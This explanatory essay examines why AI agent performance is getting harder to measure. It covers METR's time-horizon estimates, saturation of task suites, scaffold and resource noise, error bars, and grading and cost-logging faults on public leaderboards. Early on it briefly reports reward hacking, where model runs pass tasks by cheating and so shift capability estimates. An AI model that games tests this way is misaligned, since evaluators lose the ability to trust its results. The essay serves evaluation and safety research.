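To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee argues that nobody could tell whether this sudden acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, and he quotes David Rein of METR, who calls the measurement "extremely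 noisy."

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and it considers longer measurements with that task suite unreliable. Its June estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored reward hacking, where a run passes by cheating. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. When a suite has few hard tasks left, this choice can affect the estimate more than anything about the model does.

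Adding more runs on the same tasks would not help much. Suppose all 31 long tasks took a person eight hours each, and the slope was 0.4. A model with a 60-hour horizon would complete about 24 of them on average, and one with a 240-hour horizon about 27. Luck in the choice of tasks could easily move either number by two or three, so the test could hardly distinguish the two models even though one horizon is four times the other.

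For safety, the missing upper limit is worse than the missing comparison. A developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it can't carry out a month-long cyberattack without help. Failures on week-long tasks would support this claim, especially if the evaluators had tried hard to get the model to succeed. But if the longest task takes 30 hours and the model passes nearly everything, the results are consistent with a horizon of either two days or two months, so they give no reason to believe that the model can't carry out the attack.

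Developers then have to rely on other evidence. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how Anthropic asked researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no. Their answer is relevant because they work with the model, but it is an opinion about a system their employer wants to release. Outside evaluators can also examine how a company uses its models, as METR did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

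Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that the suite runs out of hard enough tasks only at 50% success. He argues that there is still plenty of room at 80% or 95%, and that a tool that fails half the time is unreliable. The formula supports his point about reliability. Extended to 95%, the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about two minutes, although such a long extrapolation can't be taken literally. This is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to replace an engineer for two days, but it does much less to make up for the missing upper limit. An attacker who can try ten times and keep the one attempt that works does not need 80% reliability, so room at that level is little reassurance about misuse.

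### The cost of staying ahead

METR can measure longer time horizons by writing longer tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build more. If it made its longest tasks eight times longer, models' time horizons would have to double three times to catch up. This would take about 11 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, midway between METR's figures of 89 and 131 days. Writing, checking and timing the tasks would use up some of those 11 months.

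Timing human experts on long tasks is expensive. If two experts each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, they work 3,200 hours in total, more than all the human attempts behind the original suite combined. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed elsewhere for skilled work, this costs $480,000. The actual cost would be higher because some attempts fail, as about half did on HCAST. At that rate, if failed attempts took as long as successful ones, METR would have to pay for more than 6,000 hours to get two successful times per task.

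If the tasks were eight times longer, two attempts at each would take 25,600 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. METR might still finish quickly by hiring many people at once, but it would need dozens of specialists willing to spend over six weeks on a problem whose solution won't be used. Each doubling of the models' horizons doubles the cost of timing people, and each new set of tasks stays useful for no longer than the one before.

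Estimating task times is far cheaper than measuring them, and METR already relies on estimates for 26 of its 31 long tasks. But an error limited to long tasks would distort the trend, because only recent models' horizons depend much on those tasks. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about six and a half times. If the estimates for long tasks were double the true times, up to one of those doublings would be false, and the true doubling time could be nearly a fifth longer.

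Some people at METR doubted early on that new tasks could keep up with agents' abilities. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, says it is no longer plausible that agents will still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. It says METR's capability team might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure the true horizon through the end of the year. It also mentions agents that had written a web browser or a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Such projects have very precise specifications, so they may show how agents perform under the best conditions more than how they perform on a typical long task.

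METR has also tried a measure with no fixed top score, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made 82 improvements, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% gain, then gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

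An agent can't saturate the speedrun the way it can a pass-or-fail task, because a faster method may always exist. But the result covers only one problem and depends on a very uncertain estimate of human costs, based on interviews with two contestants and a language model's estimates of the effort. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at first seemed to make progress, but their gains were noise.

### The November 2026 update

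In November, METR published the next version of its time horizon, with a new suite, TH2, as part of a wider review of models' ability to do AI research. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

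In one judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models were weak at open-ended work.

These tasks help with the ceiling, because leading models still fail them, but they need human grading, which METR had largely avoided. All the original tasks had automatic scoring, so once METR had written a grader, it could run an agent hundreds of times at little extra cost. By contrast, a person has to read a new evaluation to judge whether it would be useful to a researcher, and different people may disagree. As the tasks become longer and more open-ended, METR has to pay more both to measure how long people take and to judge whether the agent succeeded.

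### Benchmark tasks and real work

Automatic scoring is also one of the main complaints about the original suite. Witkin argues that METR's tasks are so contrived that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences from ordinary work, which includes having no other agents to cooperate or compete with and no serious penalties for mistakes. In ordinary work, a programmer repairing a hotel's bookings system may have to ask the receptionist what counts as a night, and can't delete the live database and start again.

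Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both, so the trend did not seem to depend on messiness. This answers the objection only for tasks like the ones they tested, and even the messiest of those had an automatic grader. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress on the full range of a software engineer's work could be meaningfully slower.

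In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's horizons with records of how OpenAI and Google use agents in their own research. He concludes that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a real research task agents can complete, and that the gap is widening. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours between March and October 2026, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

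METR's formula converts these percentages to rough horizons. The two groups of tasks are one doubling apart, so the difference between their success rates gives the slope, about 0.7 in March and 0.5 in October. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Claude Mythos Preview in May, so Naam is right about the gap, even allowing for different models and different ways of estimating human time. The implied doubling time of about five months is slower than METR's recent trend, though still fast.

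At 80% success, which Naam emphasises, the same calculation gives 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, hardly any growth. This is weak evidence, because there are only two percentages per month and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the same records can support both sides, since OpenAI's agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but remained unreliable on fairly short ones. The 80% horizon is more relevant to when agents can work unsupervised.

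A single time horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. Naam acknowledges that METR understands the gap between its tests and real work and has been working to improve the tests. The gap is partly an advantage for safety researchers, because tidy tasks with clear goals let an agent show its best performance, which is what a test for dangerous capabilities needs. But such tasks are a poor guide to how much useful work a company will get from the same agent in the near term.

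### Whose hours, and are they equal?

Witkin's other complaint is that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people. When METR had contractors fix issues in its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A five-hour horizon in contractors' time might therefore correspond to between 17 minutes and an hour for someone who knows the code.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, examined how errors in the human times would affect the results. METR had treated each task's human time as exactly known. Including the uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3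 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole line on METR's chart up or down without changing its slope. So Witkin's objection is much stronger against the claim that a model can do five-hour tasks than against the claim that horizons double every few months. ErnestScribbler identifies one bias that could change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones. He could not test this without more of METR's data.

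Even perfect human times might not form a scale of ability with equal steps. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, Gregory Lewis argues that benchmark scores usually rank models correctly but can't show how far apart they are. A small increase in score might correspond to a huge gain in capability or to almost none. If so, researchers can't use benchmark scores to answer questions that require equal steps, such as whether progress is accelerating.

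The time horizon does not fully answer Lewis, because the hour is a real unit but measures task length, and the formula assumes that every doubling in length makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the data for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Outside this range, the relation was close to the one METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

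The first GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. Most of the growth between them was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder, so part of the rapid rise may reflect the tasks more than the models. This does not apply to progress above 30 minutes, and according to Fithian's results, the later doublings represent larger gains in ability than many of the earlier ones. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. METR's November update includes an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

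## Why the same model gets different scores

METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect could not isolate the effect of the harness. To isolate a cause, researchers have to keep the model and tasks fixed and vary one part of the setup at a time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the memory and processor power of the agent's container. This changed a Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 percentage points, while the top models on leaderboards for such benchmarks are often only a few points apart.

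### Memory and processor limits

Anthropic ran the benchmark on a Kubernetes cluster and noticed that its scores did not match those on the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because a container broke, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The cause was how the cluster enforced each task's resource specification.

Container software has two settings for a resource such as memory. The guaranteed allocation is the amount it reserves for the container in advance, and the kill threshold is the amount at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic's cluster set both to the amount in the task's specification, which left no margin. If the bookings task specified two gigabytes and the agent briefly needed slightly more to install a package, the cluster would kill the container and the run would fail. The official leaderboard's sandbox provider lets containers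 exceed their allocation for a while.

Anthropic measured the effect by running the benchmark with the same model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | about +2 points, not significant |
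| None | 0.5% | +6 points |

Up to three times the specification, the main effect of the extra resources was fewer container crashes. This barely raised the success rate, because most of the agents whose containers had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The agents were solving tasks in ways that the smaller containers had not allowed.

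In one task, `bn-fit-modify`, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a large set of Python data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which works under either limit. A tight limit therefore rewards methods that use little memory, while a generous one also rewards agents that know how to use heavy tools. Both abilities are reasonable to test, but scores obtained under different limits don't measure the same thing. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should probably choose the generous limit, since a real attacker can rent a bigger machine.

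Anthropic recommends setting the kill threshold above the guaranteed allocation, with a gap chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a threshold of three times the specification. The p-value for the change in success up to that threshold was 0.40, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 40% of the time. But an experiment of this size could easily miss a real effect of one or two points from the extra memory, which would matter to anyone claiming a two-point lead.

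The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory, but it does not report a significance test. Its staff also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because model providers respond more slowly when busy, but they did not measure this. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, documents its hardware for this reason in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

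### Ten runs of the same agent

Scores also vary when nothing in the setup changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

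These ranges would grow with more runs, since a longer series is more likely to include a very lucky or unlucky one. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, does not grow in this way. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time.

Repeated runs differed even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely token and should produce the same output each time. This was partly because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how it groups requests. The runs varied at least as much as they did at the higher temperature. Lowering the temperature also reduced one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the scaffolds, so it changed what the test measured without making it more precise.

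Small differences early in a run can grow into different outcomes. In one task, the model Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles lists of pages. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect this effect to be stronger on longer tasks, but did not test this.

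Results on individual tasks vary much more than the average. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software repair, solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt in one scaffold. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Much of this variation cancels out over hundreds of tasks, so a benchmark's total score can look stable even when results on individual tasks change from run to run.

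### A different scaffold

Bjarnason and colleagues also provide some of the cleanest evidence on how scaffolds affect scores. Devstral-2, a coding model, solved 63.5% of tasks in their own simple scaffold, nano-agent, and 34.9% in another, R2E-Gym. That gap of nearly 29 points is far too large to be random variation between runs. Different limits on tool calls may explain part of it, since nano-agent allowed 500 and R2E-Gym allowed 100.

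Changing the scaffold can also reverse a ranking. At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B by 4 points in nano-agent but lost by 3 in R2E-Gym, even though its developers had trained it in R2E-Gym. With ten runs on each side, random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reversal. At the temperatures its developers recommend, however, DeepSWE-preview won in both scaffolds, so any one of these four comparisons alone could easily mislead a reader.

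*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports a similar experiment with three leading models and three scaffolds, using two runs on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold kept the whole conversation and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold compressed the history and retried failed calls. The full scaffold also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier step.

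| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by only 2.5 to 5. The paper also counts six ranking reversals among nine possible comparisons. These reversals are weak evidence because they depend on gaps of 0.5 to 5 points, and half a point is one success in 200 attempts. The experiment can't show that scaffolds generally matter more than models, because the experimenters chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and built very different scaffolds.

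The paper's other figures come from other sources, and some are hard to trace. The SWE-bench Verified ranges for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking come from an Epoch AI newsletter, which refers readers to Epoch's review of the benchmark. That review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* by Brand and Denain (2025), came out two months before GPT-5, so its original version can't be the source of the GPT-5 range. The two SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, and the page has since changed.

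The largest gaps are 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly 48 for o4-mini, on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. The paper cites *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) as the source of these figures. Sonnet 4.5 is not among the nine models in that study, so its figure may come from the project's online leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that scaffolds can fail silently, in which case a bug would account for part of such a gap.

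The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, through different providers. Some providers rejected requests or cut answers short, and one setup ignored the instruction about how much the model should reason. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

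One simple scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but it may understate what each can do. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models explore more and score noticeably higher in their developers' scaffolds than in a generic one.

### Standard errors and the number of tasks

Even with a fixed scaffold, provider and machine, a score is an estimate based on a limited number of tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. If each task counts as a success or a failure, it is

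SE = √(r · (1 − r) / n)

where r is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. An agent that solves 60% of 66 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 66), or about 6 percentage points. One that solves 80% of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 48% to 72% for the smaller benchmark and from 76.5% to 83.5% for the larger one. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

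This calculation treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the error into two parts. One comes from the choice of tasks, since another sample might have been easier or harder. The other comes from the agent's luck on each attempt. With K attempts at every task, the standard error of the average is

SE = √((V + W / K) / n)

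where V measures how much the success rate varies from task to task and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Repeated attempts reduce only W, while more tasks reduce both parts. Ten thousand runs of the bookings task would show almost exactly how often the agent repairs that program, but they would not show whether the program is typical of software repair.

In Miller's example, tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The formula then gives these errors:

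| Design | Number of runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 66 tasks, one attempt each | 66 | 6.2 points |
| 66 tasks, ten attempts each | 660 | 3.9 points |
| 66 tasks, unlimited attempts | – | 3.6 points |
| 660 tasks, one attempt each | 660 | 1.9 points |

For the same number of runs, new tasks reduce the error about twice as much as repeated attempts, but they take more work because someone has to write and check each one. A common mistake is to treat ten attempts at 66 tasks as 660 independent results, which gives an error of 1.9 points instead of 3.9. Treating related tasks as independent also understates the error. When Miller accounted for reading-test questions that shared a passage, the standard error tripled.

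*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals for including only the variation between runs. Those intervals are correct for performance on the benchmark's own tasks, but too narrow for command-line skill in general.

A few total scores also give a poor estimate of the variation between runs. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported a standard deviation of only 0.49 points over six runs on a 300-task benchmark and called the variance relatively low. However, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 17.9% to 23.9% with a second attempt. That 6-point increase equals W, so the formula implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the six runs probably agreed so closely by luck.

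### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt the same tasks, researchers can compare them task by task. Easy tasks that both solve and hard tasks that both fail then cancel out, so only the tasks where the agents' results differ affect the comparison.

Suppose one agent solves 400 of 500 tasks and another solves 415, a lead of 3 percentage points. If the researcher treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the lead could easily be chance. But if the task records show that the agents differed on only 35 tasks, with the second agent solving 25 of them and the first solving 10, the standard error falls to 1.2 points and the lead is statistically significant. If they had differed on 75 tasks, with the same lead of 15 tasks, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the lead would be uncertain again.

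Wang derives a rule of thumb from many such comparisons: with one attempt per task, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single agent's score. A significant lead therefore needs to be about 12 points on the 66-task benchmark and 3.5 points on the 500-task one. Averaging several attempts can lower these thresholds a lot, because most of the remaining noise between similar models comes from luck on each attempt. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference fell from 11 points without pairing to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging.

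Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs a comparison needs:

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × σ / d)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, each agent needs 36 runs of the whole benchmark to detect a difference of 1 point, nine for 2 points and four for 3. These numbers account only for random variation between runs, so a difference detected on these 500 tasks may not hold on others.

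### A three-point and a forty-point improvement

Suppose alignment researchers train one version of a model with a new method and another without it. On 500 test scenarios, the version trained without the method follows its safety instructions 80% of the time, and the version trained with it 83%. If each version was run only once, Wang's rule suggests that the difference could be chance. The researchers should run both versions several times on the same scenarios, with the same scaffold and resource limits, and alternate between them so that slowdowns at the provider affect both equally. They should then analyse the differences scenario by scenario.

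The two versions come from the same original model, so they will tend to succeed and fail on the same scenarios, which makes a difference between them easier to detect. In Wang's example, two training runs started from the same model. Their difference on SWE-bench Verified was 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison, which is not quite significant. Averaging each run's results over five successive stages of training raised this to 3.5 standard errors.

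The standard error also depends on the starting rate. If the method reduces a rare bad behaviour from 4% of scenarios to 1%, the standard error of the difference is only about 1 point, even without pairing. So the same 500 scenarios can provide good evidence for this three-point improvement but poor evidence for a rise from 80% to 83%.

Testing a model repeatedly doesn't remove the randomness in training, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained in the same way can get different scores. Careful researchers therefore train several models with the method they are testing and several without it. Researchers who try ten methods and report the best one may also be reporting a chance result. If none of the ten works and the comparisons are independent, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods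 for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, finds that claims about rankings hold up only after correcting for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

Researchers can also check their noise estimates by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. If the comparison still shows an improvement, the researchers have underestimated their noise. Such underestimates seem to be common, since the paper cites Messing's finding that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

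Using Miller's formula and the assumptions of his example, about 22 scenarios with one attempt each would be enough to detect a forty-point improvement, compared with nearly 3,900 for a three-point one. Differences in memory or luck between runs, at the sizes measured so far, also could not explain most of a forty-point gain.

A change of scaffold could produce a forty-point difference, since the largest reported gaps between scaffolds are about that size. For example, the new method might teach the model to write longer answers, which the scaffold cuts off before the model takes any action. A test that counts harmful actions would then show a large improvement. More runs in the same scaffold would only make the wrong result look more certain. The researchers should read some of the trajectories and test both versions of the model in a second scaffold. If the forty-point difference remains,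 the scaffold is probably not the cause, but the grader could be, since both tests share it.

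## Hidden grading and logging errors on two public leaderboards

A grading fault on one public leaderboard made a scaffold look 13 percentage points worse than its rival, and the page showed no sign of a problem. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton University, exists partly to prevent such faults, and its team built a shared evaluation harness to remove common programming errors from agent tests. Kapoor and colleagues used the harness for 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks and published all the trajectories. They used a language model to help read the trajectories, found that one scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test, and withdrew its results.

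Liu found the 13-point fault and three others in a November 2026 audit of HAL and τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark with its own leaderboard. Liu used only published records and ran no agents. The audit is a single-author preprint, but HAL's maintainers reproduced the three HAL errors on their own archive.

### A changed booking that nobody graded

The grading fault affected τ-bench Airline, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In this benchmark, an agent changes flight bookings in a database for a customer played by a language model. HAL ran the same models in both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for this benchmark, and its own Generalist scaffold, which also runs on other benchmarks.

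Suppose the customer asks to move a return flight from Sunday to Monday. The Generalist agent looks up the booking, finds a Monday flight that the airline's policy allows and calls the tool that changes the booking. The database now contains the right flight. The agent's loop is finished, so the scaffold sends the customer a closing message, such as "Your return flight is now on Monday", and exits.

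Like many conversational tests, τ-bench runs its grader only after a particular tool call or a stop marker from the simulated customer. Transferring the customer to a human would have triggered the grader, but this agent made no transfer. The simulated customer did not ask for the closing message and usually doesn't reply to it with the marker. The scaffold has already exited, so the marker can't arrive in a later turn.

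The grader therefore never runs, and the harness stores a 0. The grader would have reset the database, run the reference solution and found that the result matched the agent's.

The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. Half of the Generalist's ungraded conversations had nine actions or fewer, far below any limit, so running out of time does not explain the missing grades. The Generalist could reliably get a grade by giving up and transferring the customer.

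Liu replayed the recorded tool calls in the version of τ-bench that HAL had used and applied the benchmark's own grading rule. On the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while the Tool-Calling scaffold's barely changed. Across the nine models that HAL had run in both scaffolds, the 13-point gap between them disappeared.

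The two scaffolds tie only on average. Tool-Calling still scores higher with seven of the nine models, though by two points or less with four of them. The Generalist scores 10 or 11 points higher with the other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model had only one or two runs in each scaffold, so random variation could explain most of these individual gaps.

Much of the Generalist's gain also comes from tasks in which the agent should not change the database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. Tool-Calling benefits from the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but these passes are weak evidence of skill. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The evidence for this smaller gain is much firmer, because the agent's own tool calls include the required change in all 23 of the ungraded conversations that passed.

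In March 2026, HAL's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* showed OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, scoring 56% in one scaffold and 18% in the other. These scores looked believable because the gaps between scaffolds described in the previous section were just as large. A reader could reasonably have concluded that a general-purpose scaffold severely hurts performance in customer service.

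Better tasks would not have solved this, because an agent scores 0 on even a perfect task if the grader never runs. The airline benchmark does have flawed tasks, as SWE-bench does. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

### Costs counted twice

HAL also reports what each run cost, so readers can see whether a slightly better agent is far more expensive. Its harness logs model calls with a library called Weave. When a scaffold calls a model through a wrapper library, the log can contain one entry for the wrapper and another, nested inside it, for the provider's software. Both entries describe the same response and list the same tokens, but HAL's code added up every entry, so it counted the call twice.

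The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For example, the leaderboard listed a run of Claude Opus 4.1 in Tool-Calling at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. Either price is plausible for 50 customer service conversations.

The error distorted cost comparisons because it doubled the costs of only some runs. Whether a run was affected depended on which libraries it used, which varied with the scaffold and the model's provider. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs with one scaffold had correct costs, while most runs with the other two were recorded at about twice their true cost. Suppose two agents score equally, and one costs $40 and the other $60. If HAL doubles only the first agent's cost, that agent appears to cost $80, and a reader looking for the cheaper agent will choose the wrong one.

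HAL's team had removed duplicate entries when preparing trajectories for its own analysis, but the code for the cost column did not remove them.

### The grader's actions in the agent's record

To grade a conversation, τ-bench runs the reference solution with the same function that runs the agent's actions. This function adds each action to a list. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions, so a record of the flight change in Tool-Calling would show two changes to the booking, one by the agent and one by the grader.

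Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had called no tools, but the record showed the complete reference solution, so the agent appears to have worked through the task correctly.

Liu separated the model's actions from the grader's by comparing each stored list with the tool calls in the model's logged output. Among records whose reference solution had at least two steps, replaying the stored list reproduced the recorded grade 70% of the time. Replaying it without the grader's actions did so 92% of the time, which is good evidence that Liu removed the right ones.

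Deleting the end of each list does not always remove the grader's actions. When a Generalist conversation ended with a transfer, the harness added the closing message after grading, which left the grader's actions in the middle of the list. Liu's first report missed 73 conversations for this reason and was corrected on 2 November.

This error matters for safety research because researchers increasingly study trajectories as well as scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a pass or fail can conceal harmful behaviour, such as charging a customer more than double the correct amount, and uses τ-bench Airline as its example. A researcher who used HAL's action lists to count how often agents changed bookings would also count changes that the grader made. Anyone who trained a model on those lists would be training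 it partly on the benchmark's correct answers.

### Old conversations under new graders

τ²-bench includes a command that regrades saved conversations after its developers change the grader, which is supposed to keep old and new results comparable. Liu regraded public files with four versions of the software and found that the new grades could themselves mislead.

The developers disclosed one correction, to the grading of banking tasks in release 1.0.1, and warned that scores from before and after it were not comparable. The correction reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise rankings among 17 leaderboard entries and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

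An earlier release, 1.0.0, had changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The developers listed the changes but did not warn that they affected comparisons. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old conversations, 77 grades changed, some to pass and others to fail. Models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

The largest error involved telecom support. Sierra, the company behind τ²-bench, explains in *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* that the benchmark has two modes. In interactive mode, the agent guides a simulated customer who must do part of the work, while in solo mode the agent does everything itself. For example, a solo agent can switch a customer's mobile data back on directly.

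The regrading command identifies solo conversations by looking for one agent name. Four files in the project's repository came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command treated them as interactive and left out the tools for operating the customer's phone. When it replayed the step that switched on mobile data, the tool was missing, so the phone stayed broken and the command graded a successful repair as a failure.

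The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and one went from 0.99 to 0.17. The command printed a warning for each missing tool but continued, because the developers had made it lenient to handle old files, and then reported an ordinary-looking pass rate. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, so the name check was clearly the cause.

### Warnings beside uncorrected numbers

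Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added warnings to the leaderboard. The warnings say that some listed costs are too high and that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. They also tell users to remove the reference solution's actions from a record before treating it as the agent's.

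HAL archived its code repository in July, and its published costs, scores and records were still faulty on 3 November. A warning on a website won't reach someone who downloaded the records earlier or copied a score into a paper. Liu suggests including a machine-readable list of known errors in the archive itself.

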